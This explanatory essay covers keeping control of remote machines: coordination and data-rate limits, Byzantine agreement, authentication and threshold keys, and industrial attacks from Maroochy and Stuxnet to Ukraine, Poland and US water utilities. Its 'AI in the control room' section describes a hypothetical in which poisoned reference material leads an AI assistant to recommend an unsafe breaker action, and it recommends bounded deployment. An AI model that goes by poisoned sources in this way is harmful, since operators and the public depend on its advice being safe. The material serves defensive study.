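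Halpern and Moses trace the difficulty of coordinating an attack over an unreliable channel to common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A guaranteed joint attack requires all of these levels, and each delivered message adds at most one. They prove that when delivery is uncertain, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so without any communication.

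That exception is useful because the parties can agree on a default, such as a timeout, before they separate. If a working device closes its valve whenever ten seconds pass without a valid message, an operator who stops sending can count on the valve closing, however bad the link is, as long as nobody can forge her messages.

Designers can also settle for a high probability. If each message vanishes one time in ten, independently of the others, then six copies of an order will all vanish only one time in a million. (The order has to be harmless when repeated. "Set output 12 to 0" can arrive six times, but "open the valve another 10 percent" cannot.)

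Repetition achieves far less against an adversary who chooses which messages vanish. The best defence known is a procedure that the computer scientists Varghese and Lynch devised in the 1990s, which uses a secret random number. The generals exchange messages for R rounds. At the start, one of them draws a number between 1 and R and includes it in his messages. Each general tracks his level, which rises by one with each step he can confirm in the sequence "I have heard from him", "I have heard that he has heard from me" and so on. At the end, he attacks if he knows the number and his level has reached it. The two levels never differ by more than one, so the generals disagree only if the secret number equals the higher level. An adversary who does not know the number can arrange this with a probability of at most 1/R.

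Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, proved that no procedure can do better. The proof assumes that either general can veto the attack, that both must attack if both are willing and every message arrives, and that the adversary cannot see the random numbers. The earlier bound was 1/(R + 1), and its proof in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) resembles the argument that removes the last message. When every message arrives, each general is certain to attack. Removing one level of a general's knowledge can lower his chance of attacking by no more than the permitted chance of disagreement. With no levels left, he must almost never attack. His chance of attacking must therefore fall from 1 to nearly 0 over about R levels, so the permitted chance of disagreement must be at least about 1/R.

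The generals therefore need a million rounds to reduce the risk of disagreement to one in a million against an adversary, compared with six copies when messages are lost only by chance. Secrecy also matters here, although it did not for the order to close a valve. An adversary who can read the number can stop the exchange at the level that makes disagreement certain.

### When messages arrive too seldom

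A valve stays where it is between orders, but a hovering drone or a balanced rocket drifts away from its position, and the further it has drifted, the faster it goes. The simplest model of such a machine has a single number x, the distance from where it should be:

x(n+1) = a·x(n) + u(n) + disturbance

Here u is the correction ordered at each step. If a is 4, the error quadruples at every step without corrections.

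Suppose the operator knows only that x lies in a stretch one metre long. After the next step the stretch is four metres long, because any two possible positions are four times as far apart. A correction moves the stretch but does not shorten it; only new information can do that. A two-bit message identifies which quarter of the stretch contains x, reducing the stretch to one metre again. Two bits per step therefore just balance the growth, and any disturbance upsets that balance. In general, by the data-rate theorem, the channel must carry more than log₂|a| bits per step, or more than 2 when a = 4.

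*Control Capacity* (2017) represents the error in binary. Each step multiplies the error by 4, which moves every digit up two places, so two digits that were too small to matter become significant. The controller must know these digits to cancel them.

The theorem applies to the whole loop, so the slowest link limits the available rate, whether it carries readings to the controller or orders to the actuator (Franceschetti, Khojasteh and Win, *The Many Facets of Information in Networked Estimation and Control*). For a machine with several unstable motions, the minimum rate is the sum of the logarithms of their growth factors, and motions that die away by themselves add nothing to it.

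*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proves that if every step allows one choice from a fixed set of messages, the exact minimum number of messages is the whole-number part of a, plus one. For a = 4, the minimum is five. More messages give greater precision. If disturbances lengthen the stretch by up to 10 centimetres per step, the stretch settles at 50 centimetres with five messages and at 20 with eight.

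When a is below 2, two distinct messages are enough, or one bit per step. Kostina and colleagues note that many real systems meet this condition. The hard part of their proof is handling disturbances with no upper limit, because a very large one will eventually push the machine outside the range where the controller expects it. In their scheme, most bits indicate which side of the target the machine is on, and an occasional bit indicates whether it is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting and tries ever larger ranges until it finds the machine. This keeps the typical error bounded, but it can't guarantee that the error never exceeds a given size.

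In practice the required rates are small. *Foundations of Control and Estimation over Lossy Networks*, by Schenato, Sinopoli and colleagues, uses the example of a two-part robot arm balanced upright by a motor at one joint, with 200 updates per second. Its two unstable motions grow by about 6.1% and 3.3% per update, so by the theorem it needs at least about 26 bits per second. Practical schemes use more. For systems with unknown disturbances, *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems under data-rate constraints* (2026) gives a sufficient rate that is generally above the minimum, though a code tailored to the machine can bring it as close to the minimum as desired. A fast link does not help if the sensor reveals too little. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) proves a similar lower limit on the information that the sensor readings must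 contain about the unstable motions.

A message's arrival time can also carry information. Franceschetti and colleagues describe a scheme in which the sensor stays silent until its reading has changed by a fixed amount, then sends a single bit for the direction. The controller works out the state from the times of these bits. With no delay and perfectly matched clocks, the number of bits per second can be as close to zero as one likes, and the theorem still holds because the timing supplies the missing information. But an intruder who can only delay messages briefly, without reading or changing them, can then destroy part of that information, and a code attached to a message does not protect its arrival time.

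### Random loss and deliberate jamming

Suppose now that each message is as detailed as necessary but vanishes with probability p. When it arrives, the controller brings the error back to the size of the latest disturbance. When it doesn't, the error grows by a factor of a, and its square by a². The average squared error is therefore multiplied by p·a² at each step, and it stays bounded only if p·a² is less than 1:

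p < 1/a²

For a = 2 the loss rate must stay below a quarter. At a loss rate of 30%, the machine would behave well most of the time, but occasionally several messages in a row would be lost. A run of k losses has a probability of 0.3ᵏ and multiplies the squared error by 4ᵏ, so its contribution to the average squared error, 1.2ᵏ, grows with k. Using the square is partly a convention. An engineer who cares only about the average size of the error could accept a loss rate of up to 1/a, or one half. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010) shows that the limit based on the square, with a replaced by the growth factor of the fastest unstable motion, holds for lost sensor readings in a very general class of linear systems.

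Coarse messages and lost messages make each other worse. If each message that arrives has r bits, the condition that Franceschetti and colleagues give becomes:

p·a² + (1 − p)·a²/4ʳ < 1

For a = 2, the tolerable loss rate is 20% with two-bit messages and just under 24% with three-bit messages. Longer messages cannot raise it above 25%. The usual measure of a channel, the average number of bits it delivers, is therefore misleading for control. With long enough messages, a link that loses 30% of them can deliver any amount of data per second, but it still cannot keep this machine's squared error bounded.

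Acknowledging each order that arrives also helps. Schenato and colleagues compare networks with and without these acknowledgements. With them, orders and sensor readings each have their own loss limit, and both limits are 1/a² for a machine with one state variable. Without them, the controller cannot determine which of its orders took effect, so its estimate of the machine's state is less certain. The two limits then depend on each other, and the machine tolerates less loss overall. The comparison assumes that every acknowledgement arrives within the same time step, which a network that loses orders usually cannot guarantee.

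When a = 2, a jammer who blocks messages at random needs to block only one in four. A jammer who can choose when to transmit needs to block far fewer. Blocking ten messages in a row out of every thousand is an average loss of only 1%, but each run of ten multiplies the error by 1,024. Conversely, the machine could survive losing two of every three messages if every third message always arrived, since the error would never grow for more than two steps in a row.

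By Schenato and colleagues' formula for a machine with one actuator, the robot arm can tolerate the random loss of about 83% of its orders. But half a second of continuous jamming blocks 100 orders in a row. In that time the faster of the arm's unstable motions grows about 370-fold, so an initial tilt of a tenth of a degree is enough to bring it down. Designers who expect a jammer should therefore specify the longest interruption the machine can survive, which can't be calculated from an average loss rate alone. The machine can survive longer interruptions if it makes fast corrections on board and receives only slow orders, such as a destination, over the link.

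### False messages

In 1982, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease asked how several parties can agree on an order when some of them are traitors. They called this the Byzantine Generals problem. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, who can then tell one another what they received. Every message arrives, and each receiver knows who sent it directly, but a traitor may tell different things to different people. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants follow the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they follow the order he sent.

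With one commander, two lieutenants and one traitor among the three, this is impossible. Suppose that the first lieutenant receives "attack" from the commander, while the second lieutenant reports having received "retreat". There are two explanations:

- The commander is loyal and ordered both to attack, and the second lieutenant is lying.
- The commander is the traitor and sent each lieutenant a different order, and the second lieutenant is telling the truth.

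The first lieutenant cannot tell these cases apart. He must attack if the commander is loyal, so he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant has to follow the "retreat" order he received. When the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant therefore attacks and the other retreats.

A fourth party makes it possible to tolerate one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what he received to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three versions he has. If a treacherous commander sends "attack", "attack" and "retreat", all three lieutenants have the same three versions and attack. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true versions and one false one, so he follows the commander's order.

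Tolerating m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 parties. If 3m were enough, three parties could each play the part of m generals, and a single traitor among the three would control only m of them. The procedure would then solve the three-party case with one traitor, which is impossible. The limit for sensors is looser, because the operator needs only more than half of them to give correct readings. She reads all the sensors herself, so a false sensor cannot report different values to different readers.

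Signatures that nobody can forge remove the difficulty, because a lying lieutenant cannot produce a signed "retreat" that the commander never sent. A treacherous commander can still sign two different orders, but the lieutenants will show them to each other, see that he is a traitor and follow a default agreed in advance. Three parties can then cope with one traitor, and larger groups with any number, provided that messages arrive within a known time.

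An intruder who can delay messages indefinitely undoes much of this gain. Since m traitors may stay silent forever, the parties have to act after hearing from only n − m of the n parties. Two such groups may have only n − 2m parties in common. If that is m or fewer, every party they share could be a traitor who tells each group something different. So n must again be greater than 3m, even with signatures.

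Agreement also does not ensure that the order is safe to follow. If an intruder who controls the commander sends the same disastrous order to everyone, all the loyal lieutenants will carry it out, and the procedure will still have met both conditions.

### What a valid code proves

The check described for device 7, in which the sender and receiver share a secret key, is called a message authentication code. Anyone who can check such a code can also produce one. If fifty devices share one key, an intruder who takes any of them apart can give orders to the other forty-nine, which is a reason to give each device its own key. The codes are also not enough for the lieutenants. A lieutenant who shares a key with the commander could have written the commander's message himself, so its code doesn't prove to anyone else what the commander ordered.

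A digital signature uses two keys. The operator signs an order with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to sign. An intruder who takes apart a device that holds only the public key learns nothing that helps to forge orders. But signatures are longer and take more computing than authentication codes made with a single shared key, which can strain small devices on slow links.

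Signatures, like the codes, need a counter or a time stamp to protect against replay. A device that uses a counter must retain the last number it accepted when it loses power. Otherwise an intruder could switch it off and on again and then replay old orders. A counter also doesn't reveal delay. An intruder can hold back order 57 and deliver it an hour later, and the device will accept it as long as order 58 has not arrived.

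A time stamp closes this gap, but an attacker who can set the device's clock back can get old orders accepted, and one who can set it forward can get new orders rejected. In a third method, which needs neither a clock nor a stored counter, the device sends a fresh random number and the operator includes it in the part of her order that the code covers. This proves that she wrote the order after the device sent the number. The method requires an extra exchange of messages, which takes time and is impossible on a one-way link.

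All of these methods prove that whoever made the code had the key, and that the message is intact and recent. They can't show who used the key or why. An operator may send an order freely, or because someone has deceived her or is threatening her family, or a thief may send it with a copy of her key. The device receives the same bits in each case, so it must respond the same way, even with a stronger code.

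Designers can make theft harder by locking the key in a chip that signs messages but never reveals the key. However, an intruder who controls the operator's console can still send orders to the chip for signing. If someone threatens the operator, the operator can enter a duress code, which looks normal but raises an alarm. This works only if the operator dares to use the code and the person making the threats does not know about it. After a theft, the owner can cancel the old key, but the cancellation has to reach every device, and the thief may be able to jam it. Keys that expire automatically avoid this problem but can also lock out the owner.

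### Sharing the power to give orders

Designers can require several keys rather than protect one key better. US missile crews work under a two-person rule, with two launch keys whose slots are too far apart for one person to turn both at once. A threshold signature scheme similarly divides a signing key into n shares. Any k of them can together produce a signature, but fewer than k cannot. The device checks a single ordinary signature, and the complete key never has to exist in one place.

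For example, when k = 2, the secret is the height at which a line on a graph crosses the vertical axis. Each holder's share is a different point on the line, away from that axis. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single share is compatible with every possible height.

Suppose that each share has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, that each holder is out of reach 5% of the time, and that all these events are independent. The risks are then:

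| Shares needed | Thief can give orders | Owner cannot give orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% |

Requiring both of two shares makes theft much less dangerous but nearly doubles the risk that a genuine order cannot go out. Requiring any two of three shares, each with a different holder, improves on a single key in both respects. In general, to withstand t stolen shares and t absent holders, a group needs 2t + 1 shares and a threshold of t + 1.

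The small numbers in the table hold only if the shares are exposed independently, and that independence is easy to lose. The holders may keep their shares on the same model of phone, log in through the same company account or sit in the same building. If a single event has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of exposing every share, the yearly risk for a three-out-of-five scheme rises from about 0.001% to about 0.1%. Adding more holders of the same kind will not reduce this shared risk. Designers can do more by varying the equipment, suppliers and locations.

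People can undermine independence too. The second of two approvers may sign whatever the first has signed, out of habit or because the first is her boss. And if one intruder controls the screens on which all the approvers read the request, they can sign an order that none of them has seen, even if they are all honest and their shares are well guarded.

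## How operators of plants and grids have lost control

When an intruder gets past the defences around an order, or finds none, the operator's orders may fail for an hour or for weeks. The intruder's orders may work instead, or the operator's screens may show something that isn't happening. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, sorts these outcomes in ATT&CK for industrial control systems, its public catalogue of attackers' methods. It distinguishes denial, loss and manipulation, each of which can affect control or view. For the operator with the tank and the valve, the six categories would look like this:

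| | Control | View |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Her orders fail while someone interferes, then work again | Her screen goes blank while someone interferes, then recovers |
| Loss | Her orders still fail after the interference has ended | Her screen stays blank until someone goes to the equipment and restarts or repairs it |
| Manipulation | The valve follows the intruder's orders or settings | Her screen shows a level that is not the level in the tank |

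MITRE's *Loss of Control* (2020) uses the term only when operators remain unable to give any orders after the attacker has stopped interfering. The term is sometimes used more broadly to include denial and manipulation of control. The narrower definition is useful because it separates loss, which lasts until someone resets, repairs or replaces equipment, from denial, which ends when the interference does. Manipulation can continue until somebody notices it.

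### Forged orders at Maroochy

In early 2000, the new sewage control system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, developed faults. A central computer used radio to start and stop pumps at 142 stations, and the stations sent alarms back the same way. Abrams and Weiss report in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* that some pumps did not run when they should have, alarms failed to reach the central computer, and stations dropped out of contact. CyOTE (2025), a research programme at Idaho National Laboratory, adds that the system raised false alarms. Staff first suspected installation errors and reinstalled all the software, but the stations' settings kept changing.

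The person changing them was Vitek Boden, who had supervised the installation for a contractor until December 1999. The council had since turned him down for a job. He drove around the area with a radio, a laptop and a stolen pumping-station computer, and sent commands using the identification numbers of real stations. The system had no security defences, so anyone with the right equipment and a station's number could send commands.

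The contractor's investigator, Mr Yager, recorded the radio traffic and traced the corrupting messages to station 14. He went there, found the station working properly, and changed its number to 3, so he knew that any later message from "station 14" was forged. On 16 March he managed to make his program ignore the false station, but the intruder then briefly shut his computer out of the network and began using station number 1. MITRE's *Maroochy Water Breach* (2023) classes this lockout as a denial of control and view. The forged commands fit its description of manipulation of control, because when the central computer sent a pump an order, the pump did something else or nothing.

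On 23 April, Boden disabled the alarms at four stations, and police stopped his car that evening. By then his commands had caused 800,000 litres of raw sewage to spill into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. At his trial he argued that malfunctions or staff errors might explain some of the messages, since identical ones had come from other identification numbers on the same day. An engineer testified that people trying to repair the damage had sent the messages from those other numbers. The system did not authenticate messages, so only the identification number distinguished the repair crew's messages from the attacker's, and anyone could choose that number.

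### False readings at Natanz

The Maroochy staff could at least see that something was wrong. The makers of Stuxnet, malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, designed it to hide such signs. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) used the code and footage of the plant to reconstruct how Stuxnet worked.

Natanz enriches uranium by spinning a gas in thousands of centrifuges, whose rotors break easily if the pressure rises. An early version of Stuxnet, from 2007 or earlier, placed itself inside the controllers that protect the centrifuges, between the plant's own program and its sensors and valves. Most of the time it passed signals through unchanged. When certain conditions occurred, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to the operators and the alarm software. While the loop played, it closed the valves through which gas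 should have left, so the pressure rose. The plant's own program kept running on the false readings, but its orders no longer reached the valves.

This attack replayed reports instead of orders. A freshness check between the controller and the control room would not have caught it, because the controller was producing the false reports and could have stamped each one with the correct time. The operators had no reason to order anything unusual, and an order to relieve the pressure through that controller would have had no effect.

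A later version, from 2009, raised the rotors' speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for a quarter of an hour. A month later, it slowed them to 120 and brought them back up. Langner shows that the replay was not part of this attack, although many accounts say it was. The malicious code suspended the plant's own program, which normally updated the speed readings in the controller's memory. Any display that took its figures from there would have shown the last normal speed, which looked right because the speed is constant in normal operation.

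Langner points out that staff in the hall could still have heard 164 centrifuges slowing down and speeding up again if they had taken off their protective headsets. They were also used to centrifuges breaking, so a few more breakages did not stand out. How much damage Stuxnet did remains uncertain. Langner found no information on how many controllers it infected, and writes that the problems at Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had a different cause.

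Langner expected others to copy these tactics, and recent attackers have achieved similar effects by simpler means. FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes intruders who altered controllers' programs and the data on operators' displays. They also disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could enter unsafe conditions without anyone being warned. At one site, the altered program still did its normal work but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits.

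### Ukraine, 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders attacked three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies within half an hour. They locked the operators out of their workstations and used the companies' own control software to open breakers, the switches that connect substations to the grid. About 225,000 customers lost power.

SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, report in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) that at least 27 substations were disconnected. That must be an undercount, because the same document lists 30 at one company alone. The intruders opened the breakers by manipulating the control systems, which required no special malware. They had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months and had learned to operate three different control systems. Malware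 helped them get in and delayed repairs, but it did not cause the outage by itself.

While the breakers were opening, the intruders overwrote the software in small devices that connect the control network to equipment in the substations, which caused the lasting loss of control. Even an operator who regained her workstation could not have closed a breaker remotely, because the devices could no longer pass on the order. SANS and E-ISAC call this "blowing the bridges". The intruders also erased workstations, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, and tied up a company's call centre with thousands of calls.

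Field staff drove to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. All service was back within three to six hours, according to SANS. *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense* (Behr and Sobczak, 2016) points to the Soviet-era manual controls that the substations still had.

The companies restored power much faster than remote control. Two months after the attack, all three were still running under constraints, according to ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016). ICS-CERT, then the US government's team for such incidents, based its account on interviews with staff and could not examine the technical evidence. SANS and E-ISAC, which also had malware samples and some logs, considered the attack confirmed.

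### Poland, December 2025

In Poland, wind and solar farms kept generating electricity after attacks left the grid operator unable to monitor or control them. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, from one of the country's national computer emergency teams, describes attacks on at least 30 farms on 29 December 2025, during a spell of snow and low temperatures. Each farm feeds the grid through a substation, usually unstaffed, where a small computer sends readings to the regional distribution company and carries out its commands. The intruders disabled these computers, which cut the company off from the farms.

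The farms kept generating electricity, but a command from the distribution company to reduce output would not have reached them, and the company could not monitor them. MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020) lists this attack as an example and notes that operators can lose their view without any effect on the physical process. The intruders also reset communication devices, changed their passwords and gave them unreachable network addresses, apparently to slow repairs.

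The national grid remained stable, and CERT Polska reports that it would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. That depends on the farms' small combined output. The intruders had enough access to put generation at risk, and in two cases they disabled relays of the kind that detect and isolate electrical faults. A farm that keeps generating with those relays disabled may be less safe than one that has stopped.

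The same morning, intruders attacked a heat and power plant serving 50,000 residents. They stopped its controllers, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system, and set a password to keep the staff from restarting or reprogramming the controllers. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the plant's operators recovered quickly by resetting the controllers to factory settings and loading saved copies of their programs. Customers lost neither heat nor electricity. Because maintenance was under way, the plant first blamed a contractor's mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks. It concludes that plants should report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks.

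### US water utilities, July 2026

In late July 2026, intruders reached controllers at US water utilities over the internet, enabled or changed the controllers' passwords, and changed their network addresses. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports that operators could no longer monitor or control the connected equipment. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, some of which led to flooding or a loss of water pressure. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports a federal count of more than 100 exposed systems that month.

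The intruders locked out the operators by changing the controllers' passwords. A controller that requires a password accepts only the most recently set one, so the operators' genuine commands were rejected. The lockout continued after the intrusion ended, which is why MITRE lists these attacks under loss of control.

The effects depended on what each controller did. A utility might lose only a reading from a controller that monitored equipment, but could also lose the equipment's function if the controller ran it. In Braham, Minnesota, the attack shut down the well and the treatment plant until operators restored service. Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain had trouble with automated controls or communications but kept water and wastewater services running manually, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. Officials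 in all four places said the drinking water remained safe. CISA (2026) reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation across the country. A loss of pressure can endanger health by letting untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

The FBI and EPA did not name the attackers. Two groups linked to Iran claimed responsibility for the Minnesota attack, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026). Such claims are weak evidence, since a group can gain attention by taking credit for someone else's attack.

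### What brought control back

These recoveries relied mostly on people at the equipment. Crews closed the breakers in Ukraine, technicians corrected settings at Maroochy's pumping stations, and staff reset the controllers at the Polish heat plant. Manual operation is effective because it bypasses almost the entire command channel. If the hand control works, a crew can close a breaker without a network, a password or a functioning controller.

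A button marked "manual" may not protect against a compromised controller if its signal still passes through that controller. ICS-CERT advises companies to plan for a control system that is actively working against the safe operation of the process. In that situation, the reliability of a manual fallback, and of the gauges that crews read while they work, depends on how independent they are of the controller. The FBI and EPA also advise utilities to practise manual operation, and say that the ability to switch to it was one factor in how badly the July attacks affected each utility.

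Operators also need saved copies of programs and settings. Such copies shortened the outage at the Polish heat plant, and CISA tells water utilities to keep a clean copy in case a changed password locks them out. The copy has to predate the intrusion, or someone has to check it. In Ukraine, the intruders had been inside for more than six months, so a copy from the previous month could have included their changes.

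Restoring a clean copy also achieves little while the intruder can still send orders, as Maroochy's staff found when they reinstalled their software and the settings changed again. Staff at the Polish plant took a similar risk when they began repairs at about 7:30 in the morning, because the intruder was active in the network until about 10:10. Closing the intruder's route first is safer, but it can prolong the outage and may be difficult when nobody yet knows what the route is. Factory resets can also destroy evidence, as they did at the Polish plant, where they erased the controllers' logs.

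In Ukraine, the attackers overwrote devices that could not be recovered, and at the Polish heat plant the intruder damaged a controller too badly for a factory reset to restore it. SANS and E-ISAC recommend that companies work out how many spares they need and arrange to borrow from one another. Borrowing works best when an attack hits one company, because after an attack on three companies at once, or on more than 100 exposed systems in a month, neighbours may need the same parts. A spare of the same model with the same settings and passwords will also be vulnerable to the same attack once connected.

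MITRE recommends a second communication channel that uses different systems and technologies from the first. The advice is sound, but these attacks provide less evidence for it than for manual work, and one of them shows that a second channel can give intruders another route of attack. Polish substations commonly use a private cellular network to communicate with the distribution company, often as a backup. The intruders entered this network from a wind farm they had already broken into and found a device belonging to the heat plant. A configuration error let any device on the network contact any other. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack by this route, and found that the same configuration was common in Poland.

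The FBI and EPA suggested private cellular networks as a way to isolate equipment nine days before CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) announced its findings about the Polish attack. The two sets of advice are compatible if the network isolates its devices from one another, as CERT Polska recommends. CERT Polska also advises plants to treat a private network they do not control as no more trustworthy than the internet. A second channel should therefore differ from the first and connect to as little as possible. A telephone call to someone standing beside the breaker is slow, but it gives an intruder no connection to the breaker's controls.

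Physical switches offer more limited independence. Some controllers have a key switch with a position that blocks changes to their program, and the FBI and EPA advise leaving it in that position except during updates. Operators should check the program before locking it, because the switch also blocks changes to a malicious program.

### When nobody is on site

Ukraine's quick recovery relied on manual controls and enough people to use them. SANS warned soon afterwards that more automated utilities might not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way. The Polish substations illustrate this risk, because companies manage them remotely to avoid keeping staff there, and someone has to travel to a site once its remote connection is lost.

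Crews spend longer travelling when an attack affects more sites. Ten crews could visit 30 wind farms in three rounds, but they would need 15 rounds for a system with 142 pumping stations, like Maroochy's. An intruder can automate the damage and reach many sites in one morning, as happened in Poland, while crews have to travel to each site. SANS notes that running a grid without its control centre also carries risks.

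Whether this delay is tolerable depends on what the machine does in the meantime. The wind farms could run without orders for a while. A sewage pump that stays off lets its station fill up, and some processes tolerate a loss of control even less well. MITRE's entry on loss of control cites a German steel mill where an attack disabled control equipment and the uncontrolled shutdown of a blast furnace caused massive damage. Designers who remove people from a site can compensate by giving the machine a safe state, in which it can remain without orders and do little harm, and a way to reach that state without the network. This is easier for a valve than for a furnace, which cannot simply stop.

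Many utilities can probably still run by hand, since most of those hit in July 2026 did so. But those were mainly municipal systems with staff nearby, so their success is weak evidence that a remote substation could do the same. A plant can also lose the people who know how to use its handwheels. A company would learn more by disconnecting a site in a drill and timing how long a crew needs to take over than by listing its manual controls.

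### AI in the control room

Operators have begun to use AI in these systems. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Australia's national science agency, examines how this affects the security of energy, water and other essential services. One of the five kinds of risk it identifies is the erosion of "control authority", people's practical ability to decide what happens. The researchers attribute this erosion to automation bias (accepting a machine's suggestions too readily), bad handovers between people and machines, and decisions that come too fast for anyone to intervene.

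In the paper's main example, a grid company uses an AI assistant that draws on manuals, incident reports and notes about the network. An adversary corrupts one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. The operator is tired and short of time, and the recommendation looks consistent with procedure, so she gives the order. The order is authentic and intact, and the breaker obeys it. The adversary does not need to touch the command channel, because manipulating the operator's information is enough to determine what she orders.

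The example is hypothetical, and the survey is a qualitative synthesis that doesn't measure how often such failures occur. The example's mechanism is still credible, because operators at Natanz and at US plants have already faced false displays. A persuasive explanation could be harder to doubt than a false number. None of the five attacks described above depended on an AI system at the victim's end, so AI would add to the existing weaknesses.

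Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", in which the company limits what the AI system can reach and change, isolates it from other systems, keeps a way to undo its actions, and requires a person to approve the important ones. Approval is the least convincing of these measures, since in their example the operator approves the unsafe action. Approval would protect her better if she could check the recommendation against a source independent of the assistant, such as a separate instrument or a call to the substation. Hard limits on which breakers the assistant may operate do not depend on her judgement.

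They also find that researchers often test protections offline on models they can inspect, while utilities have to run continuously with old equipment, incomplete readings and vendors' models they cannot inspect. Several utilities may also rely on the same model or supplier, so one compromise could affect organisations that seem independent. Simpler technology already has this problem. CERT Polska reports that Polish energy companies commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, and the FBI and EPA suspect that similar network set-ups from outside suppliers helped the attackers succeed at one water utility after another.

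## False orders, missed orders and silence

Maroochy's pumping stations carried out false commands, and the controllers at US water utilities in July 2026 rejected valid ones. Designing against one of these errors usually makes the other more likely.

Suppose device 7 rejects any order older than a set limit. Most genuine orders arrive within a second, but a busy network sometimes delays one by ten seconds, and an intruder needs five seconds to record an order and send it again. A limit of three seconds blocks every replay but also the operator's late orders, while a limit of twelve seconds lets both through. Adding a counter would let the device tell a replay from a late order. But no equipment in the device can tell the operator's order from one sent by a thief who has copied her key, so the device has to accept both or refuse both.

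### When to obey a doubtful order

The right amount of suspicion depends on how likely the order is to be genuine and on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that an order is genuine, given that it has passed the device's checks. Let F be the cost of carrying out a false order and M the cost of missing a genuine one. A device that obeys makes a mistake only if the order is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. A device that refuses has an expected cost of pM. Obeying is cheaper when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which rearranges to:

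p > F/(F + M)

Suppose a machine receives one genuine order a year and an average of 0.1 forged orders that get past its checks. The chance that any given order is genuine is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If the order is to launch a missile, and a false launch does 20 times as much harm as a missed one, the threshold for obeying is 20/21, or about 0.95, so the machine should refuse. With the same channel and the same forgers, if the order is to stop, and a missed stop does 20 times as much harm as a false one, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05, so the machine should obey.

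Equivalently, the machine should obey if the ratio of genuine orders to forged ones is greater than F to M. With the values above, it should obey a stop order even if forged stops are almost 20 times as common as genuine ones, but a launch order only if forgeries are less than a twentieth as common. Orders that almost never come therefore need far better protection than everyday ones. If a genuine launch order comes once a century, forged ones must get through less than once in 2,000 years.

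In practice, nobody knows p, F or M exactly, and an intruder can change them. An intruder who wants to do damage will send a false order when it does the most harm, so the average harm is a poor guide. Many machines can also request confirmation before they act, or act first and check afterwards. It makes sense to stop a train before checking the order, because a train stopped by mistake can start again in a few minutes, but a missile in flight can't be stopped and restarted.

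### Always and never

Nuclear planners have argued over these two errors since the 1950s and call the problem the always/never dilemma. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, defines it as the demand that weapons always launch when ordered but never without proper authorisation. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third demand, that civilians keep much tighter control over nuclear weapons than over conventional ones.

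Measures that serve "always" are called positive control, and those that serve "never" are called negative control. The best-known negative control is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. Modern versions sit deep inside the warhead and allow only a few attempts. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, points out that even these locks only delay someone who has the weapon. The delay still gives the owner time to recover or destroy a stolen weapon.

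President Kennedy ordered PALs for all US nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962. The weapons were on allied territory, where a host country's soldiers or an invading army might have seized them. US commanders had long resisted the locks, partly because they feared a malfunction would disable warheads in a crisis. In 1974 the defence secretary found that many short-range weapons still had no locks.

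Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a researcher, said that the Air Force was so worried about not having launch codes when it needed them that it kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman. Blair's account could still be true, since nobody has ever launched a Minuteman in war. If he was right, commanders gave up most of the lock's protection to make sure it would never block a launch.

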